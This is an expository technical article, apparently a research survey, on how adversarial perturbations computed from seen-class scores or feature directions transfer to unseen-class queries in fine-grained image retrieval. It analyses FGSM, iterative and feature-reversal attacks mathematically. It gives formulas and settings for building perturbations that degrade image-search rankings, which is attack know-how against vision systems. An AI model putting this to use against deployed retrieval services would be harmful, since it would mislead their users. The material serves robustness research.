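# Transfer of adversarial perturbations from seen to unseen classes in fine-grained image retrieval

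## Background: retrieving classes the model was never trained on, and attacking the query

Fine-grained image retrieval ranks a gallery of images by similarity to a query when the classes differ only in small details, such as two species of sparrow or one car model in two successive years. Its uses include clothing search and ecological monitoring. *Learning to Align Generative Appearance Priors for Fine-grained Image Retrieval* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of classes in such fields as open-ended. A retrieval system therefore has to rank images of classes absent from its training labels, and researchers normally test it on those classes.

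An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed by an attacker to make a neural network produce a wrong result. Adding one to a query image can push the correct matches far down the ranking. Many standard methods for computing perturbations use class scores, but in retrieval of unseen classes, those scores cover only the training classes, which don't include the query's class.

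### From an image to a ranked list

A retrieval network turns an image $X$ into a feature vector $f$, a list of numbers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, attacked a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, whose last pooling layer outputs 2,048 such numbers. The system can compute and store the feature vectors of the gallery in advance. When a query arrives, it computes one more vector and compares it with each stored one by cosine similarity:

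$$D(X_m, X_n) = \frac{f_m \cdot f_n}{\lVert f_m\rVert\,\lVert f_n\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on their directions, not their lengths. Sorting the gallery images by their similarity to the query gives the ranked list. Class labels are used only afterwards, to evaluate the ranking.

Recall@K and mean average precision (mAP) are two common scores for retrieval. For Recall@K, each test image serves as the query against the rest of the test set. The query scores 1 if at least one of the K nearest images shares its class and 0 otherwise, and Recall@K is the average over all queries. mAP takes account of every correct match. If a query has three matches in the gallery, at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, so its average precision is 0.6, while its Recall@1 is 1. mAP is the mean of the average precision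 over all queries.

Recall@1 and mAP can differ widely. The bird model of Zheng and colleagues reached a Recall@1 of 44.53% on unperturbed queries but an mAP of only 19.51%. Some papers use a variant, mAP@R, which stops at rank R, the number of other images in the query's class. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports mAP@R, so its figures are not comparable with plain mAP. The models in the attack literature are also weak by current standards. GAPan, the network that Wang, Luo and colleagues proposed in 2026, has a Recall@1 of 89.1% on the same birds.

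### Why the test classes are new

The usual test protocol goes back to *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding* (2015). Song, Xiang and colleagues trained on the first half of a dataset's classes and tested on the second half. They wanted a general notion of similarity rather than one tied to particular categories, and they could not have distinguished the two by testing on the training classes.

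The most important dataset here is CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The first 100 species (5,864 images) are for training and the other 100 (5,924 images) for testing. Cars-196 has 16,185 images in 196 classes, each defined by make, model and year. *Beyond Scalar Distances* (2026) gives the example of a 2012 Tesla Model S sedan. The first 98 classes (8,054 images) are for training and the remaining 98 (8,131 images) for testing. *Beyond Scalar Distances* follows the same convention for a third dataset of 100 aircraft variants, sorting them alphabetically and training on the first 50.

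Closed-set retrieval, in which the queries come from the training classes, is still tested separately. *Fine-grained Image Retrieval via Dual-Vision Adaptation* (2025) reports results on CUB and Cars for both closed-set retrieval and retrieval of unseen classes. The difference is large for an attacker because, in the closed-set case, the model was trained to score the query's true class.

### The classification head

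Many researchers train a retrieval network as an ordinary classifier. They add one linear layer on top of the feature vector, the classification head, which computes

$$p = Wf + b$$

The rows of $W$, $W_1$ to $W_K$, are the class-prediction weights, one row for each of the $K$ seen classes. The score of class $k$ is the dot product of $W_k$ with $f$, plus a constant $b_k$. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and training raises the probability of the correct class.

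If the model is trained on 100 bird species, its classification head has 100 rows, one per species. The head can only assign a bird of an unseen species to one of those 100, which doesn't help find other images of the bird's actual species. Retrieval therefore uses only $f$ at test time.

The seen classes still influence $f$. Wang, Luo and colleagues note that if the training species differ mostly in head colour, the network may learn to overweight the crown, even though telling apart new species with similar heads would require the wing pattern or beak shape. Wang, Shi and Li (2025) argue in *Adversarial Reconstruction Feedback for Robust Fine-grained Generalization* that class supervision can give similar-looking heads from two species dissimilar features simply because the labels differ.

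Some retrieval networks are trained without a classification head. Panum and colleagues replaced the last layer of an existing classifier with one that outputs a vector of 128 numbers, and trained it with losses based on distances between images. An attacker who wants class scores from such a network must first train a head for it.

### Perturbing the query

The query is the natural place to attack. Ke (2025), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning*, observes that when a system matches an input against stored vectors, the attacker can influence only the input, since the stored vectors are fixed. The gallery may also hold millions of images, and perturbing them all would be slow. Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning the attacker wants the true matches to rank as low as possible and does not care what replaces them. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (2019) studies targeted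 attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular result.

A perturbation budget, epsilon ($\epsilon$), limits how much any pixel can change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each colour value rise or fall by at most 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is about 0.031. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used budgets of 16 or less in most of their experiments, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Zheng and colleagues used 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16.

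The attacker's access to the model matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge but can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the victim model. At least among classifiers, an image altered to fool one network often fools another.

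Three class-score attacks recur in this literature. All three use the loss $J(X, y) = -\log p(y \mid X)$, which is small when the model gives class $y$ a high probability, and its gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_X J$. In classification, $y$ is the true class. The head has no row for the true class of an unseen bird, so Zheng and colleagues substituted a pseudo-label, the seen class $y_{max}$ to which the model gives the highest probability.

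The **fast gradient sign method**, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step:

$$X' = X + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{max})\big)$$

It treats the loss as linear near $X$. If the loss were exactly linear there, the best use of the budget would be to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which is what the formula does.

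The **basic iterative method** of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$X'_0 = X, \qquad X'_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X'_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X'_N, y_{max})\big)\big\}$$

The clipping function moves any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. The step size $\alpha$ is 1 and the number of steps is the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\,\epsilon$, which gives ten steps for $\epsilon = 8$ and twenty for $\epsilon = 16$. Zheng and colleagues adopted these settings, but their printed formula adds each step to the original $X$ instead of to the previous result. This is presumably a mistake, because the formula as printed would never move a pixel by more than 1.

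The **iterative least-likely class method**, also from Kurakin and colleagues, reverses the approach. It picks the class $y_{min}$ with the lowest probability on the clean image and makes the model more confident in it:

$$X'_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\big\{X'_N - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X'_N, y_{min})\big)\big\}$$

Targeting the least likely class was meant to produce more interesting errors. On ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, an attack that only lowers the correct class's score may turn one breed of sled dog into another. The least likely class is usually something very different, such as an aeroplane. Much of that advantage should disappear with a classification head trained on 100 bird species, because the least likely class is still a bird.

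These attacks affect retrieval even though retrieval ignores the head. $W$ and $b$ stay fixed during the attack, so changing the pixels can alter a score only by moving $f$, which retrieval compares. The effect on the ranking is a by-product. *U-Turn* (2023), the journal version of the work by Zheng and colleagues, calls this influence on the features indirect. The amount of damage depends on the direction in which the weights push $f$.

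### Three situations under one name

"Transfer to unseen classes" can refer to any of three set-ups, and a result in one need not hold in another.

In one form of attack, the attacker has full access to the victim model and computes a new perturbation for each unseen-class query. The model's classification head assigns the query to a seen class, and the attacker targets that class's score. Zheng and colleagues used this setup on CUB, with a head for the first 100 species and queries from the other 100. The attacker computes the gradient from the actual query, through the same network that will rank the gallery, but for a class the query doesn't belong to.

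(b) *A fixed perturbation, or a perturbation generator, learned on seen-class images and applied to unseen ones.* A universal perturbation is one pattern that the attacker adds to every image. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, designed one to break up the neighbour relations among feature vectors. A generator is a more flexible alternative, a network that outputs a different perturbation for each image in one pass, but its weights are also learned from the attacker's training images. In both cases the attacker computes no new gradient for the query. Success on unseen images does not establish that a universal perturbation transfers to unseen classes, because those images may belong to the same classes as the training images.

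(c) *The perturbation is computed on a surrogate model whose classes differ from the victim's.* The attacker may have the query itself, but only has a network trained to separate other classes. A test across two models belongs here only if their training classes differ. Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tried them on a DenseNet-121, but both models were for pedestrian retrieval and apparently had the same training identities, so the experiment measures transfer between architectures rather than between sets of classes.

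These situations can also combine. For example, a generator trained against an ImageNet classifier and then used to attack a bird-retrieval system falls under both (b) and (c).

### How unseen the test classes are

"Unseen" here means absent from the labelled data of a particular training run, though the network may still have processed such objects during pretraining. In 2015, Song and colleagues started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds and vehicles. Zheng and colleagues and Panum and colleagues later did the same. GAPan starts from ImageNet-21K, a version with many more classes.

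The overlap in CUB extends to individual photographs. The dataset's official page, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*, warns that some of its images are also in ImageNet, and that the CUB test set may therefore overlap with a pretrained network's training data.

Zero-shot learning, the task of classifying images from classes with no training examples, has the same problem: a pretrained network may already have seen some of the test classes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) checked for this overlap in *Zero-Shot Learning*. In a split of CUB into 150 training and 50 test species, they found one test species, the indigo bunting, among the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet subset. That count does not apply to the 100/100 split used in retrieval or to ImageNet-21K.

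They also found that accuracy was higher on classes that overlapped with ImageNet than on the rest. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, where 6 of the 10 test classes were in ImageNet, one method's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 59.9% when they chose test classes outside it. The replacement classes may have been harder, so pretraining may not explain all of the drop. On CUB, which had only one overlapping species, the same method's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.9%, which suggests that exact class overlap distorts bird results only slightly.

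The case of cars is less clear. Xian and colleagues mention vehicle types as an example of ImageNet's finer distinctions, but a vehicle type is much broader than a make, model and year. A pretrained network has probably processed cars like those in the Cars-196 test half without having to distinguish a 2012 model from its predecessor. An ImageNet classifier used as a surrogate against a bird or car system is therefore only partly a model of other classes, because it was trained on many of the same objects as the victim under different labels.

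## How the class-prediction weights steer a perturbation

Class scores depend on the pixels only through the feature vector $f$, so the chain rule splits the gradient of a class-score attack into two parts. The first part, called the push here and written $g$, is the direction in feature space in which $f$ would have to move to raise or lower the chosen score. It depends only on the class-prediction weights and the model's current probabilities. The second part converts $g$ into pixel changes.

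### The push on the feature vector

Zheng and colleagues give a formula for the direction in which an attack pushes $f$. The score of class $k$ is $W_k \cdot f + b_k$, so its gradient with respect to $f$ is $W_k$. The fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method lower the score of the top class, so they push $f$ along $-W_{max}$, where $W_{max}$ is that class's row of the head. The iterative least-likely class method raises the score of the lowest-scoring class, so it pushes $f$ along $+W_{min}$, where $W_{min}$ is that class's row.

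This is a simplification. Zheng and colleagues take the logarithm of the linear score as if the score were already a probability, which leaves out the softmax function. Softmax makes the probability of each class depend on the scores of all the others. Write $q_k$ for the probability of class $k$ after softmax. The loss is then

$$J(X,y) = -\log q_y = -(W_y\cdot f + b_y) + \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{W_k\cdot f + b_k}$$

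The first term contributes $-W_y$ to the gradient. The second contributes an average of all the rows, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial f} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k W_k - W_y$$

The attacks on the top class follow this gradient with $y = y_{max}$. The least-likely class method moves against this gradient with $y = y_{min}$, so it pushes along $W_{min} - \sum_k q_k W_k$.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the push for the top-class attacks is also

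$$g = \sum_{k \neq max} q_k\,(W_k - W_{max})$$

In this form, the push is a sum of steps from the top class towards each of the others, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model gives an unseen sparrow probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for three seen sparrows and almost nothing for any other bird. The push is then $0.35\,(W_2 - W_1) + 0.25\,(W_3 - W_1)$. If the three rows share a component that marks sparrows in general, that component cancels. This push moves the feature vector from one kind of sparrow towards two others, whereas a step along $-W_1$ would also move it away from sparrows altogether.

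The expression $-W_{max}$ cannot be right in general, because adding the same vector to every row of $W$ changes it but not the attack. The added vector shifts all the scores of an image equally, so the probabilities and the attack stay the same. The differences between rows also stay the same.

The two forms agree if the rows sum to zero and the other classes share the remaining probability equally. The full push is then $-W_{max}$ multiplied by a positive number, which the sign function discards. The first condition is realistic under weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. The gradient of the loss does not change the sum of the rows, so weight decay drives that sum towards zero. The second condition is doubtful for birds, because a few look-alike species will usually have most of the remaining probability.

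In the full form, the least-likely class method also moves $f$ away from the most likely class when the prediction is confident. With softmax, a confident prediction makes $\sum_k q_k W_k$ almost equal to $W_{max}$, so the push becomes roughly $W_{min} - W_{max}$. Zheng and colleagues argue instead that the method raises the least likely class without lowering the most likely one, so true matches may stay near the top of the ranking.

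### At most 99 dimensions out of 2,048

With 100 seen classes, there are 99 differences between $W_{max}$ and the other rows. Every push is a combination of these differences, so it lies in a subspace of at most 99 dimensions, just under 5% of the 2,048 in a ResNet-50 feature vector. An iterative attack recomputes the probabilities at each step, which changes the combination but not the subspace. The pushes of the least-likely class method also lie in this subspace.

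Moving $f$ at right angles to this subspace has no effect on the class probabilities. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a layer with fewer outputs than inputs has a null space, a set of directions that its weights multiply to zero, so inputs that differ only in those directions produce the same output. Such a move can still affect retrieval, because cosine similarity uses all 2,048 numbers in $f$ and so also depends on directions that don't change the head's output.

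When the model correctly classifies a seen bird, $W_{max}$ belongs to the bird's own species, so moving away from it makes sense. The head has no row for an unseen bird's species, so the predicted class is always wrong.

*Hyperspherical embedding for novel class classification* (2021) derives that, for a single new class and a fixed network, the best weight vector for the missing row is the average of the feature vectors of that class's images. *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights* (2017) similarly extends a trained classifier by setting a new class's weights from the feature vectors of a few examples. An attacker with such a row could push the query away from its own species. If the query were the only example, the row would be the query's own feature vector scaled to length 1. Pushing against that vector is the idea behind the opposite-direction feature attack of Zheng and colleagues.

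The wrong row matters for the ranking in a specific way. Let $u$ and $v$ be the feature vectors of two gallery images, scaled to length 1, and let $\delta$ be the change in the query's feature vector. The difference between their similarities to the perturbed query is

$$\frac{(f+\delta)\cdot(u-v)}{\lVert f+\delta\rVert}$$

If $u-v$ is orthogonal to the subspace, then $\delta\cdot(u-v)=0$ for any $\delta$ inside it, so the two images keep their order however large $\delta$ is. For example, suppose two unseen warblers differ mainly in their wing bars, and the head could separate the 100 training species without using them. A change of $f$ within the subspace could then leave the right warbler ahead of the wrong one, but it could still raise the rank of other birds that differ from the right one inside the subspace.

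### From the push to the pixels

So far the attacker has moved $f$ freely, which is not possible in practice. Let $A$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of each pixel value on each entry of $f$. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels it has 2,048 rows and 196,608 columns. The gradient with respect to the pixels is $A^{\top} g$. The fast gradient sign method takes its sign, so the feature vector moves, to a first approximation, by

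$$\Delta f \approx \epsilon\, A\,\mathrm{sign}(A^{\top} g)$$

This movement has a positive component along $g$, because $g\cdot\Delta f$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $A^{\top} g$. The rest of the movement can lie outside the 99-dimensional subspace. Even without the sign, the movement would be proportional to $AA^{\top}g$, which points along $g$ only in special cases. For example, a pixel pattern that makes a crown look redder also alters edges and textures, which affect many other entries of $f$.

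The sign function adds a further deviation because it changes every pixel by the same amount, regardless of how much the pixel matters. If the pixel gradients followed a bell curve, the angle between the gradient and its sign would be about 37 degrees (a cosine of about 0.80).

The feature vector of an unseen bird therefore also moves in directions that the head ignores but retrieval uses. This helps explain why the three attacks still lower retrieval accuracy considerably on unseen birds. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much of the movement falls outside the subspace, so we don't know how much of the drop in accuracy it causes.

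The extra movement probably differs from random noise. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared attacks with Gaussian noise of a similar size on small photographs of ten classes. The attacks broke up the clusters that the training images formed in feature space, while the noise hardly disturbed them. A plausible reason is that multiplying by $AA^{\top}$ favours the feature directions that pixel changes affect most.

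### A two-dimensional example

In a simple example, feature vectors have two coordinates and the head has two seen classes, with weights $W_1 = (1, 0)$ and $W_2 = (-1, 0)$. The difference $W_2 - W_1$ points along $-W_1$, so the simplified and full forms give the same direction. The head uses only the first coordinate.

Suppose, for example, that a seen query of class 1 lies at $(0.96, 0.28)$ and an unseen query lies at $(0.28, 0.96)$. Both have length 1, and the model assigns both to class 1. The attacker moves each along $-W_1$ with a step of 1.2, which takes the seen query to $(-0.24, 0.28)$ and the unseen one to $(-0.92, 0.96)$. The table gives the cosine similarity between each moved vector and its original.

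| Step along $-W_1$ | Seen query | Unseen query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 1.2 | −0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | −0.91 | 0.06 |

The results for large steps are consistent with the argument about misdirection. The seen query ends up pointing mostly in the opposite direction, while the unseen query keeps its large second coordinate, which the push does not change. However large the step, the unseen query's similarity to its original cannot fall below −0.28, whereas the seen query's can approach −0.96.

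For small steps the order reverses, and the unseen query turns more than the seen one. The seen query points almost exactly along $W_1$, so a small step against $W_1$ mostly shortens it, which doesn't affect cosine similarity. The same step is nearly perpendicular to the unseen query, so it turns that query. Both queries have turned by 45 degrees when the step reaches about 0.81. A perturbation based on the wrong class is therefore not necessarily weaker when the budget is small.

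A small turn can be enough to change the ranking. If a correct match for the unseen query lies at $(0.28, 0.96)$ and a bird of another unseen species lies at $(-0.28, 0.96)$, their similarities to the query before the attack are 1.00 and 0.84. After a step of 0.3 they are 0.95 and 0.97, and the wrong bird ranks first. The step can swap them because the two species differ in the coordinate that the head uses. If they differed only in a third coordinate that the head ignored, no step along $-W_1$ could swap them.

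The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Real attacks limit how much the pixels can change, and under the same limit, a seen and an unseen feature vector may move by different distances. The example's negative similarities also could not occur in a standard ResNet-50. Its last pooling layer averages values that are never negative, so the cosine similarity of two of its feature vectors is at least 0.

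### Whether a class weight really stands for its class

The argument depends on the assumption that $W_{max}$ points towards the images of its class. Researchers in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, often make the same assumption. They use the term "proxy" for a learned vector that represents a whole class. *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights* argues that proxies are comparable to the weights of a softmax classifier, and *Proxy Synthesis* (2021) describes a proxy as the centre of its class.

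Some retrieval networks are trained with the normalised softmax loss, which compares each image with one proxy per training class. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (2020) includes this loss in its comparison. In the *Proxy Synthesis* version, both the proxies and the feature vectors are scaled to length 1. The length of $f$ therefore has no effect on the scores, and an attack through this kind of head uses none of its perturbation to shorten $f$.

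Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* that attacks through the classification layer are suitable only when the attacked images come from the training categories, because the layer's rows represent specific classes.

The best evidence that rows and classes line up is a phenomenon called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets, continuing long after the networks classified essentially every training image correctly. Four things happened together:

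- The feature vectors of each class shrank towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the average of all training features, became equally long and equally far apart in angle. For $K$ classes the cosine between any two approached $-1/(K-1)$.
- Each row of the head came to point in the same direction as its class mean, again measured from the overall average.
- The network's prediction became simply the class with the nearest mean.

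The resulting arrangement is a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. With 100 classes, any two of its directions are about 90.6 degrees apart. The directions sum to zero and span 99 dimensions, the same number available to the push.

In a fully collapsed network, $-W_{max}$ points from the mean of the top class directly towards the average of all training features, so it leads a seen-class image out of its class. An image of an unseen bird species does not start from that mean, and the same direction may lead towards or away from other images of its species.

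Real networks follow this pattern to varying degrees. In *CAST*, Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between class weights and class means in five architectures on a dataset of animal photographs. The cosine was close to 1 in architectures that align the two by design, and lower in the others.

Su and colleagues tested where class-score attacks move the feature vector. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the training set) and attacked the training images in ten steps with a budget of 8. The attacked images that the network assigned to a given wrong class had an average feature vector close in angle to that class's clean mean. If the feature vector had followed $-W_{max}$ all the way, it would have ended up equally far from the means of the other nine classes, at about 84 degrees. For scale, Su and colleagues note that 0.2 radians is 11.4 degrees,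 while class means are 96.38 degrees apart.

The full form of the push explains this. Once some class $j$ overtakes the original one, $q_j$ approaches 1 and the push becomes $W_j - W_y$, which keeps moving the feature vector towards class $j$. Targeted attacks, which resemble the least-likely class method, gave a similar result. The feature vectors ended up pointing in nearly the same direction as the target class's mean, though their lengths varied.

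All of this concerns seen classes, and mostly training images. Su and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding that the collapse does not hold on test images, even those of seen classes. A perturbation probably drives an image of an unseen bird species towards some seen species in the same way, but the effect on the image's ranking depends on where its own species lies.

### How much of an unseen class lies inside the subspace

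A class-score attack may capture much of what matters about an unseen bird even though it targets only 99 of the 2,048 dimensions, because the feature vectors of many networks hardly use the other 1,949.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets that each cover one kind of image, such as food, fabric items or satellite photographs. They measured the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of dimensions the features spread over. For the dataset with 67 food classes, the effective rank was 65.3 out of 2,048, and differences between images of the same dish made up only 2% of the total variance. The effective rank was close to the number of classes for six of the eight datasets. Yang and colleagues argue that training on class labels suppresses the remaining dimensions for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar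 ones.

If bird networks behave like this, the argument about misdirection is much weaker. A trait outside the subspace would barely affect $f$, so retrieval could make little use of it. The network would have to tell unseen species apart mainly by traits that also separate seen ones, and a class-score attack can target those traits.

Yang and colleagues also tried to detect images of held-out classes by their distance from the training features. At a threshold that caught 95% of the held-out images, the ResNet-50 networks wrongly flagged 70% of the images from training classes, compared with 26% when the unfamiliar images came from a different domain. Unseen classes from the same domain evidently overlap heavily with seen ones in feature space.

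Some of their results suggest the opposite. In 28 of 30 runs on the six collapsed datasets, unfamiliar inputs had more of their feature vector outside the main subspace than familiar ones did, although "unfamiliar" here can mean either held-out classes or other domains. *NECO* (2023), a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, relies on the stronger claim that their features tend to be orthogonal to those of the training distribution. However, an unseen sparrow species is much closer to the training data than many of the inputs such detectors must catch.

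The collapse did not occur on two of the eight datasets, rock (5 classes) and waste (6 classes), where the effective rank was 308 and 79. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of images within each class. These two datasets were also among the three smallest, with 1,245 and 2,310 training images, while the five largest, which all collapsed, had at least 14,625 each. The training half of CUB has 5,864 photographs of birds in varied poses and against varied backgrounds, so we cannot predict from dataset size or image variety whether it would collapse.

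In *CAST*, Heyden and colleagues use CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to build a weight vector for an unseen class from a text description. Each new vector is a combination of the seen-class weights, so it lies in their span. The resulting classifiers match or exceed earlier methods that use no images of the new classes, which implies that the span holds a good deal of information about unseen classes. But across four datasets, including CUB, accuracy fell as more of the unseen descriptions lay outside the span of the seen ones. This measure concerns text descriptions, not image features, but it suggests that the overlap is partial and depends on the classes.

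The tightness of an unseen class also matters, because a tight cluster gives the attacker a clear region to move the query out of. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) found that neural collapse extends to new classes. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) reports that the effect on new classes grows with the number of training classes. Neither result determines where the new clusters lie relative to the head's subspace.

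The bird model that Zheng and colleagues attacked had probably only partly collapsed. They fine-tuned it for 60 epochs, compared with 350 in most of Papyan and colleagues' experiments. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse requires training well past zero training error, although the trend appears earlier. In a partly collapsed model, some of what distinguishes two unseen species should lie along the differences between class weights, where the push acts directly. The rest should lie outside those differences, where only the less controlled part of the movement can reach it.

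## Attacks on the feature vector, which need no class

A feature attack moves $f$ directly, without using the classification head. The attacker therefore doesn't have to label an unseen bird as a wrong species, and can move $f$ in directions outside the subspace spanned by the class-weight differences. The attacker must still choose a direction, and the available methods differ in how this direction is chosen and in the access they require.

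### The opposite-direction feature attack

Zheng and colleagues designed the opposite-direction feature attack (ODFA) as an alternative to pushing $f$ along $-W_{max}$. The attacker needs the victim model's weights and architecture, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the feature vector of the clean query, scale it to length 1 and store it as $u = f_X/\lVert f_X\rVert$.
2. Take $-u$, which points in the opposite direction, as the target.
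3. Change the pixels in small steps so that the scaled feature vector of the perturbed query, $v = f_{X'}/\lVert f_{X'}\rVert$, approaches the target.
4. After each step, clip the pixels to the perturbation budget.

The loss to minimise is the squared distance to the target:

$$J(X') = \lVert v + u\rVert^2 = 2 + 2c, \qquad c = u\cdot v$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity between the perturbed query and the clean one. The loss starts at 4, when $c = 1$, and would fall to 0 after a complete reversal, when $c = -1$. The squared distance from $u$ is $2 - 2c$, so pulling $v$ towards $-u$ is the same objective as pushing it away from $u$.

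Zheng and colleagues argue that the query's similarity to its true matches then changes sign, so a match that was very similar becomes very dissimilar. This is correct if $v$ reaches $-u$, but the similarity to every gallery image then becomes the negative of what it was, so the entire ranking reverses. True matches that started near the bottom would move to the top.

A standard ResNet-50 cannot produce this reversal, because its non-negative features keep $c$ at 0 or above and therefore $J$ at 2 or above. Even $c = 0$ would require every positive entry in the clean query's feature vector to become zero. Zheng and colleagues attacked this type of network, so their argument describes a limit that the attack could not reach. A network that ends in a linear layer, like the one Panum and colleagues used, can output negative numbers, so a reversal is possible.

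### Why the direction of the turn matters

If the similarities cannot change sign, the true matches must lose their places in some other way. The perturbed vector can be split into a part along $u$ and a part along some direction $w$ of length 1 at right angles to it:

$$v = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;w$$

For a gallery image with scaled feature vector $n$, the similarity to the perturbed query is therefore $c\,(u\cdot n) + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,(w\cdot n)$. When $c$ is positive, the first term alone would rank the gallery in its original order, so any change in the ranking comes from the second term, which depends on $w$.

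For example, suppose feature vectors have four entries and the clean query has the vector $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$. A true match has the vector $(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$, and a bird of another species has $(0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)$.

| Query's feature vector | Similarity to clean query | Similarity to true match | Similarity to other species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Halved: (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
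| Third entry raised: (0.6, 0.8, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Fourth entry raised: (0.6, 0.8, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The last two vectors have the same ODFA loss because the loss doesn't depend on the gallery, but only the first vector puts the wrong bird at the top of the ranking. The second turns the query towards a region with no gallery images, which lowers all the similarities and leaves their order unchanged.

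### A zero gradient at the start

A second problem is that a step along $-f$ only shortens the feature vector, which is why halving the vector in the table had no effect. The cosine similarity to the clean query stays at exactly 1 until the vector crosses the origin, then jumps to −1, and non-negative features cannot cross the origin.

The exact gradient of the loss reflects this:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial f_{X'}} = \frac{2}{\lVert f_{X'}\rVert}\,(u - c\,v)$$

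At the start, $v = u$ and $c = 1$. The cosine similarity is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero, and so is the pixel gradient. ODFA as published starts from the clean image with no added noise, so in exact arithmetic it would never change the image.

Zheng and colleagues instead give the push as $-2(v+u)$, which is $-4u$ at the first step. This is the downhill direction with respect to $v$, and it must be multiplied by the derivative of the normalisation, $(I - vv^{\top})/\lVert f_{X'}\rVert$, to give the direction with respect to $f_{X'}$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The multiplication removes the component along $v$, which at the first step is the whole push.

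Rounding errors can start the attack. They may leave tiny nonzero values in the computed gradient, and the sign function turns each of them into a full-sized pixel change. The first step then amounts to adding random noise.

From the second step on, the exact gradient is useful. Near the start, it pushes $f$ almost exactly along $w$, the direction in which the noise turned $f$, so each step enlarges that turn. Because each push also passes through the Jacobian $A$ to the pixels and back, the process resembles power iteration, in which repeated multiplication by a matrix brings out the direction that the matrix stretches most. This may be why ODFA works without any information about other birds, since it finds a direction in which the network is sensitive, and a large turn in such a direction is likely to disturb the ranking.

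The published formula would behave quite differently if implemented literally. The vector $-2(v+u)$ has a component along $-w$, so it would shorten $f$ and oppose any turn that had already occurred.

### An independent test of ODFA

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2020), in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks*, compared ODFA with their own Self Metric Attack. Their attack first adds random noise within the budget, because the gradient would not be useful otherwise, and then pushes the feature vector away from that of the clean image. They tested both attacks on Market-1501, a set of pedestrian photographs in which no person appears in both the training and test images. The budget was 5, with 15 steps of size 1.

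With a ResNet-50 trained as a classifier and the gallery ranked by cosine similarity, ODFA reduced mAP only from 77.53% to 75.65%, while the Self Metric Attack reduced it to 0.26%. With the gallery ranked by Euclidean distance, ODFA reduced mAP from 76.02% to 43.73%, and the Self Metric Attack reduced it to 2.34%.

The two attacks have the same objective for vectors of length 1, so the difference probably comes from the starting point or from how the attacks handle normalisation. An attack that mainly shortened $f$ would produce this pattern, since shortening affects Euclidean distances but not cosine similarities. Bouniot and colleagues describe ODFA only as pulling towards an artificial reference in the opposite direction, so the exact cause is uncertain.

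Bouniot and colleagues' version of ODFA also seems to differ from the original. Zheng and colleagues also ranked by cosine similarity, and their ODFA cut mAP on the same dataset from 70.28% to 38.24% with a budget of only 4. Automatic differentiation includes the derivative of the normalisation, so Zheng and colleagues' experiments may well have followed the exact gradient after a first step determined by rounding noise. Bouniot and colleagues' weak result is therefore poor evidence against feature attacks in general, especially as their own feature attack was highly effective.

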